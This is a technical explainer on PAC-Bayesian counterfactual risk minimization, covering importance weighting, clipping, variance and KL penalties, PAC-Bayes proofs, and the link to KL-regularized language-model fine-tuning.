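# PAC-Bayesian counterfactual risk minimization and KL penalties toward a logging policy

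## What is learning from logged decisions, and why is it risky to stray from the policy that made them?

Counterfactual risk minimization is a family of machine-learning methods for choosing a new decision rule from records of the decisions that an older rule made. Search engines, advertising systems and online shops produce such records in normal operation. Each record shows the result of the action the system took, but not what would have followed from the other actions. We can therefore only estimate how another rule would have done, and the estimate becomes less reliable as that rule moves away from the old one. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) named the approach and built a penalty on unreliable estimates into training. Later work derived a different penalty from PAC-Bayes theory, a part of statistical learning theory. The error bounds in this theory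 contain a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers of language models also penalize a KL divergence when they fine-tune a model on human preferences.

### The contextual bandit

The usual setting is the contextual bandit. In each round, a context $x$ arrives, the system takes an action $a$, and it receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. The system sees the reward only for the action it took, just as a gambler who plays one slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", doesn't learn what the others would have paid. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ of each action in each context, and its value $V(\pi)$ is the average reward it would earn if it ran.

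*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released a dataset of logged decisions from ZOZOTOWN, the largest fashion shopping site in Japan. The context is information about the visitor, such as age, gender and past clicks. The action is the item to display, out of 80 in the largest campaign, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Two policies ran side by side for a week in November 2019. One picked items uniformly at random and got clicks on 0.35% of displays, while the other, a learning rule called Bernoulli Thompson sampling, got clicks on 0.50%.

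The logging policy, $\pi_0$, is the policy that made the logged decisions. A usable log records the context, the action, the reward and the propensity, which is the probability with which $\pi_0$ chose that action. Swaminathan and Joachims describe such data as biased and incomplete because the log overrepresents the actions $\pi_0$ favoured and, in each context, holds no outcome for the actions it did not choose.

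### Inverse propensity scoring

The standard correction for the bias is inverse propensity scoring (IPS). It multiplies each logged reward by an importance weight, the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the logging policy's probability of it, and averages over the $n$ records:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

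An action that the new policy would take twice as often as the old one counts double. Writing $\bar r(x,a)$ for the mean reward of an action in a context, two lines show that the estimate is right on average:

$$\mathbb E[w\,r]=\mathbb E_x\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\bar r(x,a)$$

$$=\mathbb E_x\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)=V(\pi).$$

The cancellation works only if the logging policy gives nonzero probability to every action the new policy might take. If the logging policy never takes an action, the log contains no evidence about that action, however long the log is.

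An estimate that is right on average can still be far off on the one log an analyst has. Its variance is $\frac1n\left(\mathbb E[w^2r^2]-V(\pi)^2\right)$, which can be large because the weight is squared. Suppose the logging policy takes some action with probability 0.01, the new policy always takes it, the action's reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the log has 1,000 records. About ten records contain the action, and about five of those have a reward of 1. Each of the five has weight 100 and adds 0.1 to the estimate; the other records add nothing. The mean of $w\,r$ is $100\times0.005=0.5$, which is correct. Its mean square is $100^2\times0.005=50$, so its variance is 49.75 and the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{49.75/1000}\approx0.22$. Running the new policy for 1,000 rounds would have given a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/1000}\approx0.016$. Reaching that precision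 from the log would take about 199,000 records.

Choosing among policies is harder than judging one. Suppose the logging policy picks uniformly among 100 actions, each of which gives reward 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and we compare the 100 policies that always take a single action. Every policy has value 0.5, but with 1,000 records, about three times in four the highest of the 100 estimates exceeds 1, which is more than any policy can earn. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimate is picking one that was lucky in the data but is no better than the others. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023) write in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* that actions the logging policy rarely samples "may falsely appear to yield huge rewards", and that a policy that fits such accidents does badly once deployed.

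The ZOZOTOWN data show errors of this kind on real traffic. Saito and colleagues used the Thompson sampling log to estimate the random policy's click rate, then compared the estimate with its actual rate. With 10,000 records, the typical error of IPS was 0.19 percentage points, which is more than half the actual rate of 0.35% and larger than the gap between the two policies. With 300,000 records, the error fell to 0.05 points.

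An alternative to weighting is to fit a model that predicts the reward of every action. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, explain why this can fail. If one action appears a million times in the log and another a hundred times, a model that must trade off its errors will predict the common action well and the rare one poorly. The new policy may then pick the rare action because of a bad prediction. In the ZOZOTOWN test, the prediction model's error was 0.08 points with 10,000 records, lower than that of IPS, and 0.10 points with 300,000, higher than that of IPS. More data did not reduce the model's error, as one would expect if most of that error was bias.

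### Clipping

A simpler fix is to cap the weights. Strehl and colleagues replace each propensity $p$ with $\max(p,\tau)$ for some small threshold $\tau$, so that no weight exceeds $1/\tau$. With $\tau=0.05$, the weight of 100 in the worked case becomes 20. This clipping reduces the standard error from 0.22 to 0.045, but it also introduces a large bias, lowering the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.1.

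Rewards are never negative, so shrinking a weight can only lower the estimate, which biases it downward. Strehl and colleagues note that if the propensities are exact, the clipped estimate may on average drastically underestimate a policy's value but never overestimates it. When analysts have to estimate the propensities, as in their own advertising data, errors in the propensities are multiplied by up to $1/\tau$.

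Papers limit large weights in different ways. Swaminathan and Joachims cap the whole ratio $w$ at a constant $M$. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, keep the cap on the propensity, because their PAC-Bayes proof needs the new policy to stay outside the capping operation. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising on Microsoft's Bing search engine, drops records with excessive weights and bounds the reward they could have contributed.

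That last approach splits the uncertainty into two parts. The first comes from having too few records, and more of the same data will shrink it. The second comes from regions that the logging policy hardly explored, and only a different experiment will reduce it. On Bing, engineers randomly scaled the thresholds that decide which ads appear prominently and logged 22 million result pages over five weeks. Estimates of what would happen with thresholds about 18% lower closely matched a separate live test. The uncertainty from limited exploration grew sharply once the hypothetical change went outside the range that the random scaling had covered.

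### Pessimism

Clipping makes estimates cautious as a side effect. Pessimism makes caution the rule: rank policies by a guaranteed lower limit on their reward instead of by their estimated reward. Gabbianelli and colleagues give the general recipe. For each policy, compute a margin $B(\pi)$ large enough that, with high probability, the estimate is within $B(\pi)$ of the truth. Then choose the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat V(\pi)-B(\pi)$. For any competitor $\pi^*$,

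$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-B(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi^*)-B(\pi^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)-2B(\pi^*).$$

The outer steps use the margin, and the middle one uses how the learner chose $\hat\pi$. In the last term, the shortfall depends only on the competitor's margin, so adding a thousand badly explored candidate policies does no harm beyond slightly widening the margins to cover them all. If the log supports some good policy well, $\hat\pi$ will be nearly as good as that policy.

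Since the margin usually grows with distance from the logging policy, pessimism tends to keep the learner close to that policy. Gabbianelli and colleagues warn that an oversized margin outweighs the data, and that in extreme cases it favours policies with no recorded reward over policies with a good but uncertain record. They instead add a constant to every propensity, which itself biases the estimate downward, and prove that no separate margin is then necessary.

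### The variance penalty and POEM

Counterfactual risk minimization is pessimism with a margin that the learner computes from the log. Swaminathan and Joachims work with losses and an upper bound on risk; in terms of rewards, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy in the class at once,

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V_M(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{18\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)\,Q}{n}}-\frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1}.$$

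Here $\hat V_M$ is the estimate with weights capped at $M$, and $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the weighted rewards. $Q$ is the logarithm of $10/\delta$ times a count of how many effectively different policies the class contains. The constants are large. In the worked case, with $M=100$, a single policy and 95% confidence, the two subtracted terms come to about 2.2 and 8.0, for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Such a bound is vacuous: it leaves the known range of the answer as wide as before. What the method keeps is the shape of the bound. It maximizes

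$$\hat V_M(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)/n}$$

and sets $\lambda$ by trying values on held-out records.

Suppose in the worked case that the logging policy chooses an action worth 0.45 the other 99% of the time. At typical estimates and $\lambda=1$, the common action scores $0.45-0.016\approx0.43$ and the rare one $0.50-0.22=0.28$, so the learner stays with the common action even though the rare one is better. The rare action scores higher only once there are about 17,000 records. Pessimism delays a real gain here, but it protects against the many rare actions that look good by luck.

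If IPS uses positive losses instead of rewards, a policy that avoids every logged action gets an estimated loss of zero, the best possible, with zero variance. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale losses to lie between −1 and 0, which in effect assigns the worst possible loss, 0, to any action missing from the log.

Their algorithm, POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models), applies the objective to policies of the form $\pi(a\mid x)\propto\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,a))$, where $\phi$ gives features of the context and action and $\theta$ is the vector of weights to learn. The square root in the objective depends on all records at once, so the usual training on small batches doesn't work. POEM replaces the square root with an upper bound that is a sum over records, and recomputes the bound after each pass through the data.

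To test it, the experimenters took four datasets in which each item has known correct labels, and hid the labels. A logging policy trained on 5% of the data proposed label sets, and the log recorded only the number of mistakes in each proposal. Because the correct labels still exist, the experimenters can compute the true performance of any learned policy. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes converting labeled data into logs this way as common practice in recent work on recommender systems, with live traffic as the other option. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item for the versions trained on small batches.

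| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Clipped IPS, no penalty | 1.519 | 4.614 | 3.023 | 1.118 |
| POEM | 1.143 | 4.517 | 2.522 | 0.996 |
| Supervised model with all correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

POEM's penalty reduced errors on every dataset with both optimizers tested, from 25% fewer errors on Scene with one optimizer to 0.3% fewer on LYRL with the other. As the logging policy on LYRL became more deterministic, POEM continued to outperform it at first, but at the most deterministic setting POEM did only as well as the logging policy's most probable choices.

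The journal version, *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), adds a pilot at the financial data company Bloomberg, where a system had to pick the best answer to a query or abstain. Trained on about 4,000 records of thumbs up and thumbs down, POEM improved feedback by over 30%, while IPS without the penalty made it 3.5% worse. Both figures are IPS estimates from a test set of about 500 records, so they are subject to the same uncertainty that the method is meant to control. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues prove tighter bounds in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024), one for clipped estimates, which improves on the bound behind POEM, and another for weights compressed smoothly with a logarithm.

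### KL divergence and chi-squared divergence

The variance penalty depends on the logged rewards. A divergence depends only on the two policies, so one can compute it before seeing any outcome. For a single context, the two that matter are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right)^2-1.$$

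The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the importance weight over actions that the new policy takes. The chi-squared divergence is the mean of the squared weight over actions that the logging policy takes, minus one. Both are zero when the policies agree. With several contexts, we average each divergence over the contexts. The values below are for two actions, one common and one rare.

| Logging policy's probability of the rare action | New policy's probability of it | KL | Chi-squared |
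|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.61 | 99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 99.8 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 9.21 | 9,999 |

Chi-squared divergence bounds the variance of IPS, which is at most $(1+\chi^2)/n$ when rewards are between 0 and 1. The third row is the worked case, where half of $1+99$ gives the mean square of 50. KL divergence is much less sensitive to rare, large weights. In the fourth row, the new policy takes, a tenth of the time, an action that the log contains once in 10,000 records. Chi-squared is about as large as in the worked case, but KL is only 0.60. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that averaging the logarithm of the weights dampens the rare, large ones. It also gives the inequality $\exp(\mathrm{KL})\le1+\chi^2$, with no limit on how far apart the two sides can be.

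KL divergence can still indicate how much data one needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that when the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average, roughly $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. Sizing the sample by the variance can then call for far more samples than necessary. For example, suppose a policy makes 100 independent yes-or-no choices, choosing yes with probability 0.9 where the logging policy chooses it with probability 0.5. The KL rule gives a sample size of about $10^{16}$, while the variance rule gives about $3\times10^{21}$. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives necessary sample sizes from both divergences, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the gap that Chatterjee and Diaconis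 leave around their threshold.

The fourth row of the table shows why the condition matters. There, $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is about 1.8, which suggests that about two records are enough, but we cannot learn anything from two records about an action that appears once in 10,000. The logarithm of the weight is 6.9 a tenth of the time and slightly below zero otherwise, so it is far from concentrated. The estimate can therefore be useless for part of what the new policy does even when the KL divergence is small.

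### The penalty in language-model fine-tuning

Language models fit the same vocabulary. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat the model as a contextual-bandit policy whose contexts are prompts and whose actions are responses. In the usual procedure, developers fit a learned reward $\hat r$ to human comparisons of responses, and then train the policy to maximize

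$$\mathbb E_{x,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the price of leaving it. The purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy away from responses on which $\hat r$ is inaccurate, much as a bandit learner avoids actions that its log hardly contains. But the reference policy need not be the policy that collected the comparisons, and $\hat r$ is a fitted model where the bandit log holds real outcomes. Does the bandit theory justify that penalty?

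## How does a PAC-Bayes bound turn distance from a prior into a penalty?

The KL divergence in the bandit theory comes from a general theorem about learning from examples. We need to understand that theorem to judge whether the theory supports the fine-tuning penalty. We can prove it in four short steps and then apply it to policies.

### A guarantee for every posterior at once

Suppose a decision rule $h$ incurs a loss between 0 and 1 on each example. Its risk $R(h)$ is its average loss on new examples, and its empirical risk $\hat R(h)$ is its average loss on the $n$ examples in the data. If we pick $h$ before looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

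$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.039. The guarantee no longer applies if we pick $h$ because it did well on the data. The usual fix is a union bound, which lets the guarantee for each of $M$ rules fail with probability $\delta/M$, so that the chance of any failure is at most $\delta$. The margin becomes $\sqrt{\log(M/\delta)/(2n)}$, or 0.062 for 100 rules. *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example in which the best of 100 classifiers has an error rate of 0.26 on 1,000 examples, so its true error rate is below 0.322 with 95% confidence.

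The shares of $\delta$ need not be equal. We can give rule $h$ the share $\delta P(h)$, where the numbers $P(h)$ add up to one and do not depend on the data. Its margin is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h))+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If one favoured rule gets half of the total and the other 99 split the rest, the favoured rule's margin falls from 0.062 to 0.043, while the margin of the others rises only to 0.064. So $P$ already penalizes rules to which it assigns low probability. But this doesn't work for rules with continuous parameters, because each rule then has probability zero.

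PAC-Bayes bounds get around this by bounding the average risk of a whole distribution over rules. We fix a distribution $P$, the prior, before seeing the data. After seeing the data we choose any distribution $Q$, the posterior. Then for any fixed $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}+\frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

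Alquier credits this form to Olivier Catoni's 2003 work. The KL divergence here compares two distributions over rules (or over the parameters that define them), so we can call it a parameter-level KL. The divergences between policies in the previous section compare distributions over actions.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the estimate is close to the true value with high probability. Despite the "Bayes" in the name, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) point out in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* that the bounds apply to any learning algorithm that returns a distribution over rules, whether or not it uses Bayes' rule. The prior doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs either, and the bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, though it will be loose.

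Because "every $Q$" comes after "with probability at least $1-\delta$", the inequality holds for all posteriors at once on all but a fraction $\delta$ of datasets. The margin therefore stays valid when a learner uses the same data to choose the posterior with the smallest right-hand side, as pessimism requires.

### The proof

Fix a rule $h$ and a number $\lambda>0$. The quantity $n(R(h)-\hat R(h))$ is a sum of $n$ terms, one for each example, and each term has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Hoeffding showed that if $u$ is such a term, the average of $e^{\lambda u}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. (The 8 comes from the variance, which cannot exceed 1/4 on an interval of that length; for small $\lambda$ the logarithm of the average is about $\lambda^2/2$ times the variance.) If the examples are independent, the average of the product of these exponentials is the product of their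 averages, so

$$\mathbb E_S\!\left[e^{\lambda n(R(h)-\hat R(h))}\right]\;\le\;e^{n\lambda^2/8},$$

where $\mathbb E_S$ is the average over datasets that might have occurred. This is the only step that needs independence. A log can violate it, for instance if the logging policy updates itself from earlier rewards as it runs. Flynn and colleagues describe bounds for that case that rest on martingales, random sequences whose next value is on average equal to the present one.

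Next, draw $h$ from the prior and average both sides over the draw. The right side does not involve $h$ and stays as it is. On the left we can swap the two averages:

$$\mathbb E_S\,\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\!\left[e^{\lambda n(R(h)-\hat R(h))}\right]\;\le\;e^{n\lambda^2/8}.$$

The swap requires $P$ to be the same for every dataset. If we chose $P$ after seeing the data, we could put all its weight on whichever rule happened to do best on that data, and a bound for rules fixed in advance would not cover that rule. The prior may still come from other data, such as last year's records, as long as it does not depend on the examples used to compute $\hat R$.

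The inner average is now a single nonnegative number that depends only on the data. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\log\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\!\left[e^{\lambda n(R(h)-\hat R(h))}\right]\;\le\;\frac{n\lambda^2}{8}+\log\frac1\delta.$$

No posterior has appeared yet, and nothing random happens after this point. That is why the final inequality covers all posteriors together.

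The last step, the change of measure, brings in the KL divergence. It uses a formula that carries the names of Donsker and Varadhan: for any bounded function $g$ of the rule and any $Q$,

$$\mathbb E_Q[g]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log\mathbb E_P[e^g].$$

To prove it, reweight the prior by $e^g$ to get a new distribution $P_g(h)=P(h)\,e^{g(h)}/\mathbb E_P[e^g]$. Substituting $P_g$ into the definition of the KL divergence gives

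$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_g)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)-\mathbb E_Q[g]+\log\mathbb E_P[e^g].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right side is at least zero. This proves the formula, with equality exactly when $Q=P_g$. Setting $g=\lambda n(R-\hat R)$, inserting the bound from Markov's inequality, and dividing by $\lambda n$ gives the theorem.

The argument controls the gap between true and empirical risk for rules drawn from $P$, but the learner needs a bound for rules drawn from $Q$. On most datasets, $P$ gives very little probability to rules with a large gap. A posterior $Q$ can concentrate on those rules only by giving them far more probability than $P$ does, which makes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ large. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one rule $h$, the KL divergence is $\log(1/P(h))$, which recovers the union bound with unequal shares.

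The value of $\lambda$ must also be fixed in advance, but the best value, $\sqrt{8(\mathrm{KL}+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, depends on $Q$ and therefore on the data. Alquier handles this with another union bound, over a grid of candidate values. With 10,000 examples, letting $\lambda n$ be any whole number from 1 to 10,000 adds 9.2 to the KL divergence, while restricting it to powers of $e$ in that range leaves ten candidates and adds only 2.3.

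### The Gibbs posterior

For a fixed $\lambda$, a learner who wants the best guarantee should minimize the two terms that depend on $Q$,

$$\mathbb E_Q[\hat R]+\frac{1}{\lambda n}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives the answer at once if we set $g=-\lambda n\hat R$. The minimum is at

$$Q^*(h)=\frac{P(h)\,e^{-\lambda n\hat R(h)}}{\mathbb E_{P}\big[e^{-\lambda n\hat R}\big]},$$

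which is the Gibbs posterior, a name from statistical physics. It is the prior with each rule's probability scaled down exponentially in its total loss on the data. If the loss were a negative log-likelihood and $\lambda$ were 1, this would be Bayes' rule.

If two rules have equal prior probability and empirical risks of 0.30 and 0.31, and $\lambda=0.1$, the Gibbs posterior gives the worse rule a probability of 47.5% with 100 examples, 26.9% with 1,000 and 0.005% with 10,000. The weight on the KL divergence, $1/(\lambda n)$, falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 over the same range, so a divergence of 5 adds 0.5 to the bound with 100 examples and 0.005 with 10,000. The term $\lambda/8=0.0125$ does not shrink, so the whole margin vanishes as data accumulate only if $\lambda$ falls too. If $\lambda$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so does the weight on the KL divergence.

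Like the objective for fine-tuning language models, this one combines an average score with a KL divergence multiplied by a constant. Under the theorem, the constant depends on the amount of data. In fine-tuning, developers choose the constant, $\beta$, and the objective doesn't include the sample size.

When rules have many parameters, it is hard to draw samples from the Gibbs posterior, and a common substitute is to search only among Gaussian distributions. Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at $m_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, and let the posterior be centred at $m$ with standard deviation $s$. Then

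$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{\|m-m_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac d2\left[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}-1\right].$$

When the standard deviations are equal, the divergence depends only on the squared distance between the centres. A divergence of 5 corresponds to moving the centre by 3.2 standard deviations, and a divergence of 500 to moving it by 31.6. The bracketed term penalizes a posterior that is narrower than the prior. Halving the standard deviation of 1,000 parameters from the prior's value adds 318 to the divergence, even if the centre does not move. The bound is therefore tightest where many neighbouring parameter settings do well, because the posterior can stay wide there without raising the empirical risk.

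### How large the penalty is

David McAllester's theorem of 1999, the first PAC-Bayes bound for general sets of rules, contains no $\lambda$. In Alquier's statement of it, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(1/\delta)+\tfrac52\log n+8}{2n-1}}.$$

A sharper result by Andreas Maurer from 2004 leads to the form that is now more familiar:

$$\mathbb E_Q[R]\;\le\;\mathbb E_Q[\hat R]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

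Apart from the factor $2\sqrt n$ inside the logarithm, this is what the earlier bound would give if we could set $\lambda$ to its best value for each $Q$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, $2\sqrt n/\delta$ is 4,000, and its logarithm is 8.29. The margin is then $\sqrt{13.29/20{,}000}\approx0.026$ at a KL divergence of 5 and $\sqrt{508.29/20{,}000}\approx0.16$ at 500. A hundredfold increase in the divergence makes the margin about six times larger, and reducing it to 0.026 again would take about 384,000 examples.

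Maurer's own inequality is stronger than the square-root form. It bounds the KL divergence between two coin flips, whose probabilities of heads are the empirical risk and the true risk, by $(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta))/n$. When the empirical risk is zero, the margin shrinks roughly as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The table gives the margins for 10,000 examples and 95% confidence.

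| KL divergence from the prior | McAllester's 1999 bound | Square-root form | Maurer's bound at zero empirical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.0013 |
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.0058 |
| 500 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.050 |
| 5,000 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.394 |

Catoni reached a similar improvement in 2007 by another route. For a fixed $\lambda$, his bound implies

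$$\mathbb E_Q[R]\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-e^{-\lambda}}\left[\mathbb E_Q[\hat R]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the earlier objective plus a constant, so the Gibbs posterior minimizes this bound too.

None of these refinements helps if the posterior is very far from the prior. Alquier gives the example of a small neural network that classifies images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 100 hidden units and every weight equal to $+1$ or $-1$. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ such networks. A posterior concentrated on one of them has a KL divergence of about 693,000 from a uniform prior, and with 10,000 training images the margin is about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, but both figures are vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.) For many years, bounds for neural networks were normally vacuous. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel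 Roy obtained bounds for practical networks that were below 1, though still not tight. Alquier describes better priors as a very important way to tighten such bounds.

### Policies as mixtures of decision rules

The theorem concerns distributions over rules, while a policy is a distribution over actions in each context. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits* (Seldin, Auer and colleagues, 2011) connects the two by using the policy to define a distribution over deterministic rules, each of which assigns one action to every context. With $N$ contexts and $K$ actions there are $K^N$ such rules, and drawing an action for each context from the policy gives one of them at random. The paper uses this to derive a bound whose penalty depends on the mutual information between contexts and actions, that is, how much the policy uses the context.

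Take two contexts and two actions, and a policy that chooses action 1 with probability 0.7 in context A and 0.2 in context B. The four possible rules have these probabilities:

| Action in context A | Action in context B | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.24 |

The rules that choose action 1 have a total probability of 0.7 in context A and 0.2 in context B. To run the policy, we draw a new rule each time a context arrives and follow it.

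Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, prove that every policy has such a representation, even if there are infinitely many contexts. They use the same independent draw for each context, and a classical theorem of Kolmogorov guarantees that infinitely many draws define one consistent probability distribution. The result assumes that the set of rules is rich enough. A restricted family, such as rules that pick the action with the highest linear score, may not be able to represent every policy.

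A softmax policy, the kind that POEM learns, has a more practical representation. London and Sandler add noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution to each action's score $\theta\cdot\phi(x,a)$ and take the action with the highest total. For any fixed draw of the noise, this rule is deterministic, and over random draws it selects each action with exactly its softmax probability.

Different mixtures of rules can produce the same policy. In the example above, giving the four rules probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0 and 0.3, in the order of the table, leaves the behaviour in both contexts unchanged. Yet the KL divergence from the original mixture to this one is 0.08, so the penalty in the theorem depends on the mixture, not just on how the policy behaves.

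The representation is useful because a policy's value is the average value of the rules in its mixture. The theorem requires the estimate to average in the same way, so London and Sandler truncate the propensity rather than the whole weight. Suppose the logging policy took the recorded action with probability 0.25, and a new policy is an even mixture of a rule that takes this action and a rule that does not. The two rules have importance weights of 4 and 0. Capping the weights at 2 changes these to 2 and 0, which average to 1. But the mixture takes the action with probability 0.5, so its weight is 2, which the cap does not change. If we truncate the propensity instead, the weight stays proportional to the new policy's probability, so the average of the rules' weights equals the mixture's weight.

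A PAC-Bayes theorem bounds only the average over predictors drawn at random from the posterior $Q$, which can be inconvenient in ordinary prediction because users often want a single predictor. This problem doesn't arise for a policy, because the average over $Q$ is the value of the policy that will run.

What remains is to turn a logged record into a loss between 0 and 1. For a record with context $x$, action $a$, propensity $p$ and reward $r$, London and Sandler define the loss of rule $h$ as

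$$1-\frac{\tau\,r\,\mathbf 1[h(x)=a]}{\max(p,\tau)},$$

where $\mathbf 1[h(x)=a]$ is 1 if the rule would have taken the recorded action and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the records and over $Q$, this is 1 minus $\tau$ times the clipped IPS estimate of the policy's value. The factor $\tau$ keeps the loss within range, but it means that we must divide any margin on the loss by $\tau$ to get the margin on the value. With 10,000 records, $\tau=0.05$ and a KL divergence of 5, the square-root form's 0.026 becomes 0.52, for a value that lies between 0 and 1. At a divergence of 500 the margin would be 3.2. The analyst thus needs a prior close to the policies that the data will favour, and has to choose it before seeing the data. London and Sandler observe that the logging policy itself qualifies: a prior must not depend on the data, but it may have generated them.

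## Why centre the prior on the logging policy?

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior chosen before seeing the data. London and Sandler derive their training method from a Gaussian prior centred on the logging policy's parameters. The theory doesn't favour this prior over others, but it makes practical sense because a policy good enough to deploy is probably closer to a good policy than an arbitrary starting point is.

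### London and Sandler's bound

London and Sandler start from a version of McAllester's theorem, published in 2003, that is tighter when the loss is small. Write $D=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(n/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_Q[R]\;\le\;\mathbb E_Q[\hat R]+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb E_Q[\hat R]\,D}{n-1}}+\frac{2D}{n-1}.$$

They apply it to the rescaled loss from the end of the previous section, which lies between 0 and 1. Let $\pi_Q$ be the policy that the mixture $Q$ produces, and let $\hat V_\tau$ be the IPS estimate with propensities truncated at $\tau$. The average loss on the log is then $1-\tau\hat V_\tau(\pi_Q)$. The average loss on new records is at least $1-\tau V(\pi_Q)$, because truncation can only lower the estimate on average. Substituting both and dividing by $\tau$ gives their Theorem 1, written here for rewards:

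$$V(\pi_Q)\;\ge\;\hat V_\tau(\pi_Q)-\sqrt{\frac{2\left(\frac1\tau-\hat V_\tau(\pi_Q)\right)D}{\tau(n-1)}}-\frac{2D}{\tau(n-1)}.$$

The first step of the proof requires an estimate that is linear in the policy, so the truncation applies to the propensity rather than the whole ratio. The proof also does not cover the self-normalized estimator, which divides by the sum of the importance weights instead of by $n$. Dividing by this sum makes each record's contribution depend on all the other records, so the estimate is no longer a sum of independent terms. The doubly robust estimator, which uses importance weights to correct a reward model's predictions, fits the proof after small changes.

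With 10,000 records, $\tau=0.05$, a KL divergence of 5, 95% confidence and an estimated value of 0.5, the two subtracted terms are 1.16 and 0.07. The bound is vacuous and looser than the square-root form, whose margin was 0.52 in the same case. McAllester's 2003 version has an advantage only when the rescaled loss is close to zero, and here it is $1-0.05\times0.5=0.975$.

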